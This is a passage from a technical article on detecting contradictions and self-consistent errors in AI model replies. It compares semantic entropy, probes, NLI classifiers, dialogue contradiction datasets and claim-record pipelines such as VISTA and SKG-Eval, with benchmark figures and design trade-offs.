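| Probability | How likely the model found its own words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | The model's own verdict on whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
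| Probe | A small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, trained on the other set of questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy does very well on inconsistent errors and no better than guessing on self-consistent ones. Part of that failure follows from the definition. When all the sampled answers mean the same thing, semantic entropy gives its lowest possible score. Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for exactly that property, so right answers can only tie with them or look more suspicious, which keeps the AUROC at or below 0.5. (Two of the eight values are slightly above 0.5, presumably because of differences between rounds of sampling.)

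The results for the other detectors are more informative because the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't guarantee that these detectors will fail. All of them did worse on self-consistent errors, including P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is true. So when a model keeps repeating a wrong answer, there are often few other signs of uncertainty.

A second model can help detect self-consistent errors because it may not share them. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained another probe on a second model's internal activity as it processed the first model's answer. Combining the two probes raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. The method requires access to the second model's internals, so it can't use a model that a product can reach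 only through a company's interface.

Probes can also perform worse on new questions than on the data used to build them. In the study of the two small models, the researchers looked for a pattern of internal activity that marks a model giving in to pushback. On the data used to find it, the pattern had an AUROC of 0.81 for Qwen and 0.71 for Llama. On questions held out from the search, the best results were 0.58 and 0.55, below the 0.70 that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for a usable signal.

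### Consistent models that make more mistakes

If self-consistent errors are common, the most consistent model isn't necessarily the most accurate. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) even reports that in a clinical setting, the more consistent models reproduced more mistakes.

One way to measure consistency is to have a model produce something and then ask the same model to judge it. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to solve it. In another, the model gives an example of a concept and later says whether the example is valid. Neither test needs an answer key, because each measures only whether the model's two responses agree.

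Some tests are easier to pass by chance, so Mancoridis and Hitzig adjusted the scores with the formula (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance). A model whose answers agree 80% of the time on a yes-or-no test, where chance is 50%, scores 0.6. They ran 3,951 test instances on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, covering 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule and drug interactions. The average score on the "none of the above" test was only 0.40.

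For the clinical part, Mancoridis and Hitzig used descriptions of medical cases paired with errors that models had made and physicians had confirmed. They measured how often each model reproduced those errors and compared this with its consistency on the concepts involved. More consistent models tended to reproduce more of the errors, even after the researchers controlled for performance on ordinary benchmarks.

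If a model has learned the wrong starting dose for D, it could write 400 mg, check the answer against the same wrong information and approve it. A model that has learned the dose less reliably might write 400 mg and then reject it. The first model is more consistent, and its mistake is more likely to reach the user.

Still, the finding is a correlation across ten models, and parts of the method could have produced it. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads would score well on tests where agreement means saying yes, and might accept mistaken medical reasoning for the same reason. The cases all come from errors that models had already made, so the results measure how often a model repeats those errors, which may differ from how often it errs in medicine generally. The method also has each model name the concept behind each question and drops the questions where it can't, so different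 models are scored on partly different questions.

The measure also differs from what a contradiction check detects. Mancoridis and Hitzig use an active check, asking a model to review its own work under a new prompt. A contradiction check is passive, and a model could do badly on it despite doing well on the active one.

Even so, the study is a good reason not to use the number of contradiction warnings to choose between models. The number is also a poor way to judge a new version of an assistant, because training it to contradict itself less will make the warnings rarer whether or not its answers improve. The only way to find out whether they have improved is to check them against a source of truth.

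## Comparing two statements with an inference model

A product can compare two claims with an NLI classifier, a small model trained to label such pairs. Most NLI classifiers are encoders, language models that process text but don't generate it. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) use one called DeBERTa-v3-large in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*. It has 435 million parameters and needs less than 1 GB of memory on a graphics card. The text-generating models they ran alongside it are small by current standards but still nearly 20 times larger.

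The encoder receives the two claims as one text, with the premise first, the hypothesis second and a marker between them. When it processes a word, it can use every other word in both claims, so it can relate "9 a.m." in one claim to "10 a.m." in the other. This would be harder if it had to summarise each claim separately first.

A final layer then produces three raw scores: E for entailment, N for neutral and C for contradiction. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. For contradiction, the formula is

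P(contradiction) = exp(C) / (exp(E) + exp(N) + exp(C)),

where exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. If the result reaches the threshold, the product treats the pair as a contradiction. A result of 0.87 doesn't mean that 87% of such pairs really conflict. To find that out, the builder has to compare the classifier's output with labelled pairs from the product.

Suppose an assistant says that a museum opens at 9 a.m. and later says 10 a.m. It also says that entry is free and that the special exhibition costs €12, two statements that can both be true. The raw scores below are invented.

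| Premise | Hypothesis | E, N, C | P(contradiction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens at 9 a.m. | Opens at 10 a.m. | −1.0, 1.0, 3.0 | 0.87 |
| Opens at 10 a.m. | Opens at 9 a.m. | −0.5, 2.0, 2.2 | 0.53 |
| Entry is free. | The special exhibition costs €12. | −1.0, 0.8, 2.4 | 0.81 |
| The special exhibition costs €12. | Entry is free. | −0.5, 1.5, 0.3 | 0.21 |

In the first row, the three exponentials are 0.37, 2.72 and 20.09. They add up to 23.17, and 20.09 / 23.17 = 0.87.

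Two statements contradict each other regardless of their order, so an ideal classifier would give the same probability of contradiction in either order. But entailment depends on order, since "opens at 9 a.m." entails "opens before noon" but not the reverse. Training pairs therefore have a fixed order, and a classifier can learn to treat the two positions differently.

A builder can run each pair in both orders and use either the larger probability or the average. With a threshold of 0.80, using the larger probability flags the pair about opening times but also the harmless pair about prices. The average is 0.70 for the opening times and 0.51 for the prices, so averaging flags neither pair at 0.80 and only the opening times at 0.60. Using the larger probability catches more of the contradictions that the classifier detects in only one order, while averaging reduces the effect of a single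 erratic score. Which works better depends on the classifier, so both are worth testing on labelled pairs.

The builder also has to choose the right output from the inference model. *HalluScan* (2026) matches each claim in an answer to the most relevant passage of the source text and scores the answer as 1 minus the average probability of entailment. This score suits checking whether a source supports an answer, but in a conversation it would penalise most new claims, because they are neutral towards everything the assistant said before.

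Oukelmoun and colleagues instead score a claim by subtracting its highest contradiction probability from its highest entailment probability across all passages. This separates contradicted claims from merely unsupported ones, but it can hide a self-contradiction. If an assistant gives the starting dose of D as 200 mg, then 400 mg, then 400 mg again, the second claim strongly supports the third and the first strongly contradicts it, so the two probabilities nearly cancel out. A contradiction check should therefore use the contradiction probability alone.

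### From sentence pairs to conversations

In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018), Welleck, Weston and colleagues adapted NLI to chatbots that play a character. They used conversations between people who had each received a short profile, and annotators reduced the profile sentences to facts such as "I have a dog". The team produced contradictions by changing part of a fact, such as liking an activity to disliking it, short to tall, or three sisters to four. They also counted "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" as a contradiction, though one person could be both.

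A classifier trained on an older collection drawn from image captions labelled 47% of the test pairs correctly, while the same type of classifier trained on the dialogue pairs reached 90%. Even a version that received only the second sentence of each pair got 52%, by picking up on patterns in the wording. Modern classifiers learn from broader collections, but a good score on a standard NLI test may still not carry over to an assistant's replies.

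Welleck and colleagues assumed that every contradiction lies between two sentences, so they didn't test whether reading the whole conversation works better. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) tested this in *I like fish, especially dolphins*. For their dataset, DECODE, crowd workers continued existing dialogues so that the last message contradicted an earlier one, producing 17,713 contradictory dialogues. The researchers trained the encoder RoBERTa in two ways. One version received the whole history as the premise and the last message as the hypothesis. The other compared the last message with each earlier message by the same speaker and kept the highest contradiction probability.

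| Test dialogues | Accuracy, message pairs | Accuracy, whole dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people, like the training data | 93.2% | 96.9% |
| People chatting with bots | 84.7% | 70.0% |
| Written by people, with the contradicted messages removed | 78.4% | 34.4% |

The dialogues in the last row no longer contain a contradiction, yet the version that read whole dialogues still reported one about two-thirds of the time. It had probably learned what a deliberately contradictory message sounds like instead of comparing the message with the history. That would also explain why it did best on the data most like its training set.

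Half the examples in these test sets are contradictions. Nie and colleagues also ran their detectors on the bots' messages in the full, unbalanced chats, where they counted only 381 contradictory messages. The best detector, which compared messages in pairs, found 74% of them, but only 24% of the messages it flagged were contradictory. Some crowd workers were told to goad the bots into contradicting themselves, so precision could be even lower in ordinary use.

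Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, in *CDCONV*, came out in favour of reading more of the conversation. Their dataset has 11,660 Chinese conversations of two exchanges each, in which the user's second message is meant to trip up the chatbot. It covers three types of contradiction:

- The reply contradicts itself, as when a bot says it has no children, only a daughter.
- The bot confuses its role and answers as if it were the user.
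- The reply contradicts the bot's earlier reply. This type makes up about 70% of the contradictions.

RoBERTa was right 75.7% of the time when it received only the bot's two replies and 78.6% when it received the whole conversation. The best method was right 80.4% of the time. It used three classifiers in sequence, one for each type of contradiction, and gave each only the messages needed to detect that type.

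The user's messages matter because short replies often mean nothing without them. In one example, a user asks a bot which animals it likes. The bot answers "Dogs, cats" and later says that it dislikes cats. Those replies conflict only because of what the user asked. In another example, the bot says that it loves rice, then answers "I dislike!" to a question about noodles. Without that question, the second reply would seem to contradict the first.

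The two studies' results can be reconciled. Zheng and colleagues tested on conversations from the same collection they trained on, and under those conditions DECODE also found that reading the whole dialogue worked better than comparing pairs of statements. Nie and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared on different data, which Zheng and colleagues didn't test. For a product whose conversations differ from any public training set, I would start by comparing pairs.

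Comparing claims instead of raw messages should recover some of the missing context, because extraction turns "Dogs, cats" into "the assistant likes dogs and cats". It may not recover enough. Lewis and colleagues tested their claim-based system on 250 contradictory and 250 clean dialogues and reported F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

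With GPT-5 as the checker, F1 was only 24.9%, but it rose to 86.1% when the model also received the full dialogue. Part of the gap may arise because Lewis and colleagues designed the system for conversations with reference texts, and the test conversations have none. GPT-5 is also not an NLI classifier. Still, a builder who compares claims in pairs should at least test whether adding the user's question to each claim helps.

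### Where classifiers go wrong

Shil and Samui (2026), who present *SKG-Eval*, a system for scoring long conversations, argue that NLI classifiers struggle with changed numbers, opposites in different wording, and statements that are far apart. They sketch a proof but don't test a classifier on each kind of contradiction. When they replaced their own contradiction detector with an NLI model, the correlation between the system's scores and human ratings fell from 0.74 to 0.65. This is evidence against the NLI model overall, but it doesn't show which contradictions the model missed.

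**Changed numbers.** Shil and Samui argue that a classifier can miss the contradiction between "boils at 100°C" and "boils at 90°C" because the shared words dominate its representation of the two sentences, leaving the conflicting number with too little influence. This is plausible, but training can presumably reduce the problem. Welleck and colleagues included thousands of pairs with swapped numbers in their classifiers' training data.

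There is more direct evidence for numbers that require arithmetic. In one of the errors Zheng and colleagues inspected, a bot said it worked two or three hours a day and then gave its hours as 8.30 a.m. to 6.30 p.m. The classifier found no contradiction. Detecting it would have required calculating that the second answer means ten hours.

A builder can add a rule that compares numbers directly. Shil and Samui's rule checks for different numbers attached to similar relations, and adding it raised their system's F1 on changed numbers from 49% to 71%. These figures are rough because the test used six conversations written for it. As described, the rule doesn't convert units, so a product would have to convert them first.

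**Opposites in different wording.** "Watering increases soil moisture" conflicts with "the soil gets drier when you water it", but the second sentence doesn't contain "decreases" or "not". Shil and Samui argue that classifiers miss such pairs, without testing it. The nearest experiment concerns sensitivity to wording in general. *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) takes sentence pairs from standard NLI tests and replaces a word that both sentences share, for example changing "girl" to another suitable noun. The relation between the sentences stays the same, so the label should too.

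The tested classifiers included DeBERTa. The best ones did almost as well on the altered pairs as on the originals when each pair was scored separately. Their scores dropped sharply when an original counted as correct only if the classifier also got most of its variants right. The classifiers had the most trouble with replaced verbs. A product that uses such a classifier could warn users about a contradiction involving one drug but miss the same contradiction involving another.

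One explanation is that classifiers rely on surface patterns. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained BERT, an older encoder, on meaningless sentences and then tested it on meaningful pairs. BERT still scored unreasonably high, which suggests that it didn't need to understand the sentences to do well.

**Unresolved pronouns.** Suppose an assistant says "take it with food" about one drug and "take it on an empty stomach" about another. A classifier that receives only those two sentences can't tell that "it" refers to different drugs. Oukelmoun and colleagues call such pronouns the main bottleneck in their system and say they lead to false contradictions, but don't report how often this happens. Nie and colleagues point out that comparing one speaker's messages can't resolve a pronoun that refers to something the other speaker said.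 Zheng and colleagues' results show that missing context lowers accuracy, but they don't separate pronouns from other causes.

A classifier can mistake a shared topic for a conflict. In another of Zheng and colleagues' error cases, a user asks a bot twice whether it belongs to the Hui, a Chinese ethnic minority. The bot says yes both times, and the second time it adds that it comes from the city of Yulin. The classifier called this a contradiction, though a person can be both Hui and from Yulin.

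Experiments also show many false alarms. In *LegalWiz* (2025), which tests detectors on contradictions in legal documents, an NLI model found 81.6% of the self-contradictions, but only 37.3% of the pairs it flagged were real contradictions (an F1 of 51%). These figures don't show how often a shared topic caused the false alarms.

Choosing a larger classifier may not help much. *CLASH* (2026) tested DeBERTa on three collections of policy documents, and its F1 was 61%, 47% and 33%. A system built on language models reached 84%, 87% and 92%. On the collection where DeBERTa did worst, a larger version with broader training scored only half a point higher. DeBERTa judged sentences in isolation, which was especially harmful when a contradiction depended on the rest of the document. It found 39% of the conflicts over how specific a rule was, and almost none of those about time or about who had authority.

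**Evidence outside the context window.** Every encoder has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). If a builder feeds in a whole conversation and cuts off what doesn't fit, the encoder can't detect contradictions with the missing part. Two short claims always fit, so this problem arises only when the encoder reads long text. Work on checking answers against long documents includes a clear experiment on this problem.

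### Encoders that read whole documents

Much recent work on encoders aims to check an answer against documents given to the assistant. *LettuceDetect* (2025) takes up to 4,096 tokens of documents, question and answer combined, and gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsupported. Adjacent tokens above 0.5 form a span that a product can highlight. Unlike earlier detectors of this type, it has no NLI training. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) extends the method to Danish and Icelandic.

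Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Faithful*, raised the input limit of an encoder of the same family from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000. The hard part was preserving its ability to connect distant passages. Encoders usually learn by predicting hidden words, and most hidden words are easy to predict from their neighbours, so with ordinary training on long documents the model learned to ignore distant text. Liu, He and colleagues instead chose words that appeared in both halves of a document and hid them in the second half, so that the model had to use the first half to predict them. They also penalised changes to the parameters that mattered most to what the model had already learned.

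On RAGTruth, a public test of answers written from supplied documents, the extended model had an F1 of 77.0% for detecting faulty answers, compared with 79.2% for the large version of LettuceDetect. Those documents are short, at most 2,632 tokens. The researchers also built a test of 337 samples averaging about 17,500 tokens, in which a language model had inserted false passages into half of the answers. A model limited to 8,000 tokens cut off text in 95% of the samples and detected 6% of the false content. The extended model detected 55%, with an F1 of 50%, which implies a precision of about 46%.

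This is a big improvement, but the encoder may still be unable to link two statements within its 32,000-token window. In a separate test of how far back it could retrieve a word, the extended model was reliable up to about 2,000 tokens and performed poorly at 4,000 or more. Two conflicting answers in a long conversation can easily be further apart than that. Putting the two claims side by side avoids the problem, if the product can find the right pair.

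Liu and colleagues also measured speed. The times below are per text, calculated from how many texts the model processed each second.

| Length of text | One at a time | In batches of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 16 ms | 2.1 ms |
| 8,000 tokens | 17 ms | 10.9 ms |
| 16,000 tokens | 36 ms | 32 ms |
| 24,000 tokens | 67 ms | 63 ms |

The encoder can also stop early. On the researchers' validation data, stopping after 16 of its 22 layers made it about 1.4 times as fast and lowered F1 from 95.5% to 92.8%. Stopping after 11 layers doubled the speed, but F1 fell to 81.2%.

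None of these figures measures how accurately a model detects self-contradictions. LettuceDetect and the model of Liu and colleagues flag text that the documents don't support, but an assistant's earlier replies don't support most of what it says next, even when they don't contradict it. A builder could train the same kind of encoder to mark only contradicted text, but would have to measure its accuracy separately.

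Accuracy also varies a lot with the type of text. Oukelmoun and colleagues split each answer into claims and check every claim with an NLI classifier. Their system's F1 was 73% to 77% on summaries of news articles, but at best 36% on summaries of dialogues, where only 22% of its flags were correct. They suggest that informal structure and changes of speaker make dialogue harder. Assistants usually write more formally than people talk, so F1 on an assistant's answers might fall between these two results.

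### When a small classifier is the right choice

A small classifier is a good choice when the product has to run on the user's own device. The text never has to leave the device, and the same pair of statements always gets the same score if the software doesn't change. A language model small enough to run there may perform worse. On the news summaries, Oukelmoun and colleagues asked compressed models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge the answers directly. Gemma 2 had an F1 of 59% and Llama 3.1 only 32%, both well below the system with the NLI classifier. These were 2024 models, so newer small models may do better.

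Speed is also a good reason to use the classifier, but only if the product limits the number of comparisons. At 3.9 claims per reply, the twentieth reply adds about 4 claims to 74 earlier ones. That creates 302 new pairs, including those within the reply, and checking each pair in both orders takes 604 runs of the classifier. At 2.1 ms per run, this would take about 1.3 seconds. Shil and Samui measured 1.4 seconds per turn for GPT-4o when it read the whole conversation and rated the latest reply. The hardware and tasks differ, but comparing every pair clearly gives up much of the classifier's speed advantage. It also makes false alarms more likely, even when the error rate is low. If the product first picks out the ten pairs about the same thing, the classifier needs only about 42 ms.

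For most products, a small NLI classifier is probably best used as a first pass, with a language-model judge making the final decision. *LegalWiz* combined the scores of an NLI model and a judge, weighted by their confidence, and F1 on self-contradictions rose to 89.5%. HaluGate, a hallucination detector, uses an NLI model as a filter. If only flagged pairs go to the judge, every contradiction the classifier misses is lost, so the classifier's threshold for flagging a pair should be low. At the 81.6% recall that *LegalWiz* reports for NLI alone, the filter would drop almost one in five contradictions before they reached the judge.

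A classifier can also work alone if the claims are short and formulaic, such as opening times or prices, and the builder has enough labelled pairs to train it. The training data should resemble the conversations in which the product will be used. Liu and colleagues found that adding datasets in which 89% to 100% of the answers were faulty made their model too quick to flag errors. Training methods that gave extra weight to the rare faulty tokens had the same effect. Half of the examples in DECODE and more than a third of those in CDCONV are contradictions, so a classifier trained only on these datasets would probably also flag too much in a product where contradictions are rare.

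## Keeping a record of claims across a long conversation

Comparing every claim with every other can become slow in a long conversation, even with a fast classifier. Ten replies with four claims each give 40 claims and 780 pairs, 60 within a single reply and 720 across two replies. The number of pairs across replies grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. With four claims per reply, r replies give 16 × r(r − 1)/2 such pairs, so 50 replies give 19,600.

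Comparing more pairs also produces more false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless pair in 200, then 720 pairs produce 3.6 false alarms on average, even though the conversation most likely contains no contradiction. A product therefore needs to find the few recorded claims worth comparing with each new one.

Skipping the pairs within a reply would save less than 8% of the comparisons, and it would miss other cases besides the "seventeen" clip. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, examined 50 contradictory replies from each of eight chatbots. For seven of the eight, at least four of the 50 replies were also internally inconsistent. One chatbot wrote that it had been to a place and that the place was in a country it had never visited.

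### What to store

Splitting each reply into claims requires an extra call to a language model, but a judge that compares longer passages makes more mistakes. Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested two judges on pairs of passages, where the newer passage held between one and six claims. One judge found about 85% of the contradictions whether the newer passage held one claim or six, but its precision fell from 92% to 82%. The other judge, whose prompt made it choose a single pair of claims to compare, found 86% of the contradictions when the newer passage held one claim and only 52% when it held six.

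The extractor should take claims only from the newest reply. Otherwise, it could record an old claim again under a new turn number. *CIG* (2026), a paper on measuring how much each contribution adds to a group discussion, gives a prompt with this rule. The prompt allows the model to use earlier messages to work out what "it" or "there" refers to, and caps the output at 30 claims per message.

Earlier messages still help resolve references. VISTA's accuracy at spotting unsupported replies fell from 81.7% to 77.2% when Lewis and colleagues withheld these messages from its extraction step. Removing the worked examples from all of its prompts lowered accuracy more, to 70.2%.

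Each entry also needs the name of the speaker. In one conversation that Sato and colleagues collected, a speaker mentioned taking photographs in the snow, and the other replied that it had rained all weekend in their own area. A chatbot continuing as the first speaker then said how much it had enjoyed the rain. If the record doesn't separate the two speakers, it already contains both snow and rain, so the chatbot's mistake looks like a repetition of an earlier claim.

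The record must include withdrawals as well as assertions, and an extractor can easily miss them. Lewis and colleagues tested whether VISTA recognises refusals to answer, and VISTA missed 19 of 250. In 7 of those, the extractor had left out the sentence in which the assistant refused. Like a refusal, a withdrawal such as "ignore the dose I gave you" has little factual content. A builder should therefore tell the extractor to list withdrawals. Otherwise, the record will keep the old dose as a current claim and the product will flag the correction as a contradiction.

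A warning may need to quote the assistant exactly, but the claims on record are rewordings of its replies. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in a voice agent that joins meetings and corrects people when they misstate a shared document. The software numbers the document's sentences, the language model outputs only the number of the relevant sentence, and the software looks up the exact words. A claim record can likewise store sentence numbers from the assistant's replies, so that the product compares the rewordings but shows the user the original sentences.

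Jarvis also keeps a ledger of unresolved errors. It removes an error only after a fixed rule confirms that the correct value appears in the recent conversation, so it doesn't rely on the model alone to decide that someone has corrected the mistake. In synthetic discussions, Jarvis stayed silent in 97% of the 720 cases where the speakers corrected themselves. A product usually has no document that gives the correct value, but it could mark an old claim as withdrawn only when a correction mentions both the old value and the new one.

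### Finding the claims to compare

Filing claims under the thing they describe can reduce the number of pairs to compare. If 40 claims divide evenly among eight things, each group has 10 pairs, which makes 80 instead of 780. However, this misses contradictions between claims filed under different things. For example, "This cake contains no animal products" belongs under the cake, but "the batter needs two eggs" might be filed under the batter.

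The alternative is to search by similarity. An embedding model turns each claim into a list of numbers, and claims about similar things get similar lists. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. If the product compares each new claim with only the five nearest claims from earlier replies, ten replies need at most 176 comparisons instead of 720, and 50 replies need at most 976 instead of 19,600.

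*CLASH* gives an idea of how well this works on a large scale. One of its collections is a local government's personnel policies, with 1,755 clauses and about 1.5 million pairs. Keeping only each clause's 25 nearest neighbours left about 31,000 pairs, or 2%. But a clause such as "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could be about leave, overtime or purchases, so the researchers had a language model add a sentence before each clause saying what the clause does and whom it covers. The share of known contradictions that the search retrieved then rose from 74% to 98%.

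Those contradictions were probably easier to retrieve than an assistant's would be. The researchers wrote them by altering existing clauses, for example by changing a deadline, so the two versions often share most of their words. When Zahweh and colleagues uploaded revised copies of documents with a few answers swapped, their similarity filter missed only one of 211 conflicting passages. When they used independently worded contradictions from Wikipedia, only 84.2% of the pairs were similar enough to pass the filter. Their judge recognised 67.4% of the Wikipedia contradictions when it received every pair, but the filter and judge together would catch only 59.5%. An assistant that contradicts itself ten replies later will usually word the claim differently, so the Wikipedia results seem the better guide.

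Similarity also doesn't distinguish a contradiction from a repetition. Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, illustrate this with the sentence "The town had 1,200 residents in 2010". A paraphrase with the same figure agrees with it, and a sentence with 1,400 contradicts it, but all three have similar embeddings. Banerjee and Usbeck built a test from real Wikipedia edits, where each query paraphrases one version of a sentence and contradicts the other. Cosine similarity ranked the contradiction above the agreeing sentence for only 1.2% of the queries.

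A builder shouldn't merge stored claims just because they are similar. Merging would keep the record short, but it could combine a claim of 1,200 residents with a claim of 1,400 and erase the contradiction before the system compares them. A safer rule is to merge two claims only if each entails the other.

Banerjee and Usbeck also trained a search method that looks for disagreement directly. Their model gives each passage a set of values in addition to its embedding, and scores a stored passage d against a query q as

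score = cosine similarity + α × clash(q, d),

where the clash is close to zero if the two sets of values match and grows with the squared distance between them. A development set determines the weight α. The method ranked the contradiction first for 39.9% of the queries, compared with 12.1% for the previous best method. That is a large improvement, though it still fails on most queries. The values turned out to encode mainly which numbers a sentence mentions and not how large they are, so "about 1,200" and "1,250" look as contradictory as 1,200 and 9,000. Such an index may be useful for millions of documents. A single conversation has at most a few hundred claims, so ordinary similarity search followed by a proper comparison is simpler and more accurate.

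### How VISTA uses its record

VISTA processes each reply in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the claims, using the earlier conversation to resolve pronouns.
2. For each claim, the model receives a reference text and the record so far, and answers "verified" or "unverifiable".
3. The model sorts each unverifiable claim into one of four categories: contradicted, lacking evidence, abstention ("I don't know"), or out of scope, which covers opinions and personal experience.
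4. Verified and out-of-scope claims join the record. The rest do not.

The last step suits VISTA's purpose of checking replies against documents, but it would make a contradiction check miss conflicts between unverified claims. Suppose the assistant gives the starting dose of D as 200 mg and there is no leaflet to check it against. The claim lacks evidence, so it never enters the record, and when the assistant later says 400 mg, the check has no earlier dose to compare it with. A product should store every claim the assistant makes, whether or not it has been verified.

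It should also avoid treating the record as evidence that a claim is true. In one of Lewis and colleagues' examples, a speaker calls Elvis the king of rock and roll. The reference text doesn't cover this, but VISTA marks the claim as verified because the same speaker said it earlier. That is harmless with Elvis, but a wrong dose that got into the record could be marked as verified when the assistant repeats it.

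By default, the verification and sorting steps don't receive the conversation, which causes a problem in Lewis and colleagues' example about the assistant's brother. In the conversation, both replies are clearly about the same brother, who can't live both in the city and out of town. Each extracted claim is readable on its own, but it mentions only "the assistant's brother", so the two claims could be about different brothers.

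### Testing VISTA on contradictions

The 250 contradictory and 250 clean dialogues in Lewis and colleagues' contradiction test come from the RGM ("response generation models") data, a collection that Sato and colleagues built.

Sato and colleagues selected existing small-talk conversations that end with a follow-up question about something a speaker said earlier. In one, a speaker has hurt a toe doing ballet, and the other asks how often they practise. Eight chatbots, including an early ChatGPT, each wrote the next reply, and one answered, "I don't do ballet myself". Three crowd workers labelled every reply. A reply counted as contradictory if at least two of them saw a contradiction, and as clean only if none did. This gave 10,503 contradictory and 17,271 clean replies.

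The data has some features that matter for interpreting results:

- The chatbots took over one speaker's part, so they were contradicting statements they hadn't written.
- In 77% of the contradictory replies, the contradicted statement comes directly before the question. In only 2% does it come five messages before.
- Replies that only one worker found contradictory are in neither group, so the test leaves out many borderline cases. Such cases are common in chatbots' replies. When one worker saw a contradiction, both of the others agreed only 30% of the time, compared with 78% for contradictions that people had written on purpose.

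The collection is also useful for training. A detector trained on the human-written contradictions in DECODE was right 95% of the time on other human-written examples, but only 54% to 66% of the time on the chatbots' replies, where guessing would give 50%. Training on the same number of examples from other chatbots raised accuracy to between 69% and 80%. A classifier's training data should therefore include contradictions that language models produced, preferably from the product's own assistant.

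The table shows the F1 scores from the VISTA test. "Plain judge" means the model read the dialogue and gave a verdict without extracting claims.

| Checking model | Record only | Record and conversation | Conversation, no record | Plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9% | 86.1% | 85.1% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 82.0% | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.6% | 74.6% | 69.9% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6% | 72.7% | 50.0% | 65.0% |
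| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 42.7% | 19.1% | 67.0% |

Every model did much better when it could read the conversation as well as the record, mostly because it found more of the contradictions. GPT-5's recall rose from 15.2% to 86.4%.

Along with missing context, VISTA's sorting prompt may have contributed to GPT-5's poor score with the record alone. The prompt defines "contradicted" as contradicted by the reference text, but these dialogues have no reference text. It also gives a claim about having seen the *Mona Lisa* as an example of "out of scope", because the claim concerns personal experience. A model that follows these instructions closely would put "the assistant has never done ballet" in the same category, whatever the record contains. This could explain why GPT-5 scored far below the older GPT-4o. A builder who reuses the pipeline should rewrite the prompt so that the model first checks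 whether the claim conflicts with an earlier one.

**Strong models don't need the record here.** With GPT-5, removing the record lowered F1 by one point, and the plain judge beat the full pipeline. The judge had a precision of 91.6% and a recall of 86.8%, which works out to 217 contradictions found and 20 clean dialogues flagged. The pipeline with the conversation found 216 contradictions but flagged 36 clean dialogues. Splitting the replies into claims therefore added false alarms without finding more contradictions.

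**Most weaker models benefit from the record.** Removing it lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by 23 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 24, but Qwen3-32B's by only 5. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the record helps because weaker models have trouble finding the relevant earlier statement in a raw conversation. But some models are too weak for the task even with the record. Given both the record and the conversation, Llama-3.1-8B found only 31% of the contradictions. Its higher score as a plain judge is misleading, because it flagged nearly every dialogue, including about 88% of the clean ones, and flagging every dialogue would give an F1 of 66.7% on this test.

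The F1 scores also overstate how useful the record would be in a product, because half of the test dialogues contain a contradiction. With GPT-4o, the full pipeline scored higher than the plain judge because it found 207 contradictions instead of 159, but it also flagged 48 clean dialogues instead of 18. At those rates, in 10,000 conversations of which 1% contain a contradiction, the pipeline would catch about 19 more contradictions than the judge and raise nearly 1,200 more false alarms.

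VISTA's results on the 888 hand-labelled claims show the same problem. GPT-5 found 6 of the 8 contradicted claims but also wrongly labelled 22 others as contradicted, half of which merely lacked evidence, so its precision was 21%.

VISTA is also slow. Lewis and colleagues report that a dialogue in which VISTA checks every reply takes between 10 seconds and 3 minutes, depending on the model. A reply with four claims needs one call for extraction, four for verification and up to four more for sorting. This speed is fine for evaluating an assistant overnight, but a live product would have to send several claims in one call or run the check in the background, in which case the warning may appear after the user has read the reply.

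### Typed facts and fixed rules

SKG-Eval, Shil and Samui's scoring system, records claims in a form that ordinary code can compare. A small language model converts each reply into triples of subject, relation and object, such as ⟨skipping breakfast, slows, metabolism⟩. The system then uses embeddings and fixed rules, so the same triples always produce the same result.

The extractor also labels each triple as a statement, advice or a hypothetical. A second label marks the property as exclusive if only one value can be true, such as a person's birthplace, or additive if several can, such as the languages a person speaks. This second label prevents a false alarm over "she speaks Greek" and "she speaks Danish", which have the same form as two conflicting birthplaces.

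The system merges subjects with nearly the same name (a cosine similarity of at least 0.80) into one entry in the record. It compares each new triple with earlier triples under the same entry and applies the rules below in order, stopping at the first that matches.

| Rule | When it fires | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Only one of the relations contains a word such as "not" or "never", and the objects are similar | 0.95 |
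| Opposites | The relations are opposites on a fixed list, such as "increases" and "decreases" | 0.88 |
| Guards | The pair isn't comparable, for example because one triple is advice and the other a statement | No flag |
| Numbers | The relations are similar and the numbers differ | 0.92 |
| Exclusive values | The relations are nearly identical, the objects differ, and only one value can be true | At least 0.60 |
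| Drift | The relations are fairly similar and the objects partly similar | 0.45 to 0.90 |

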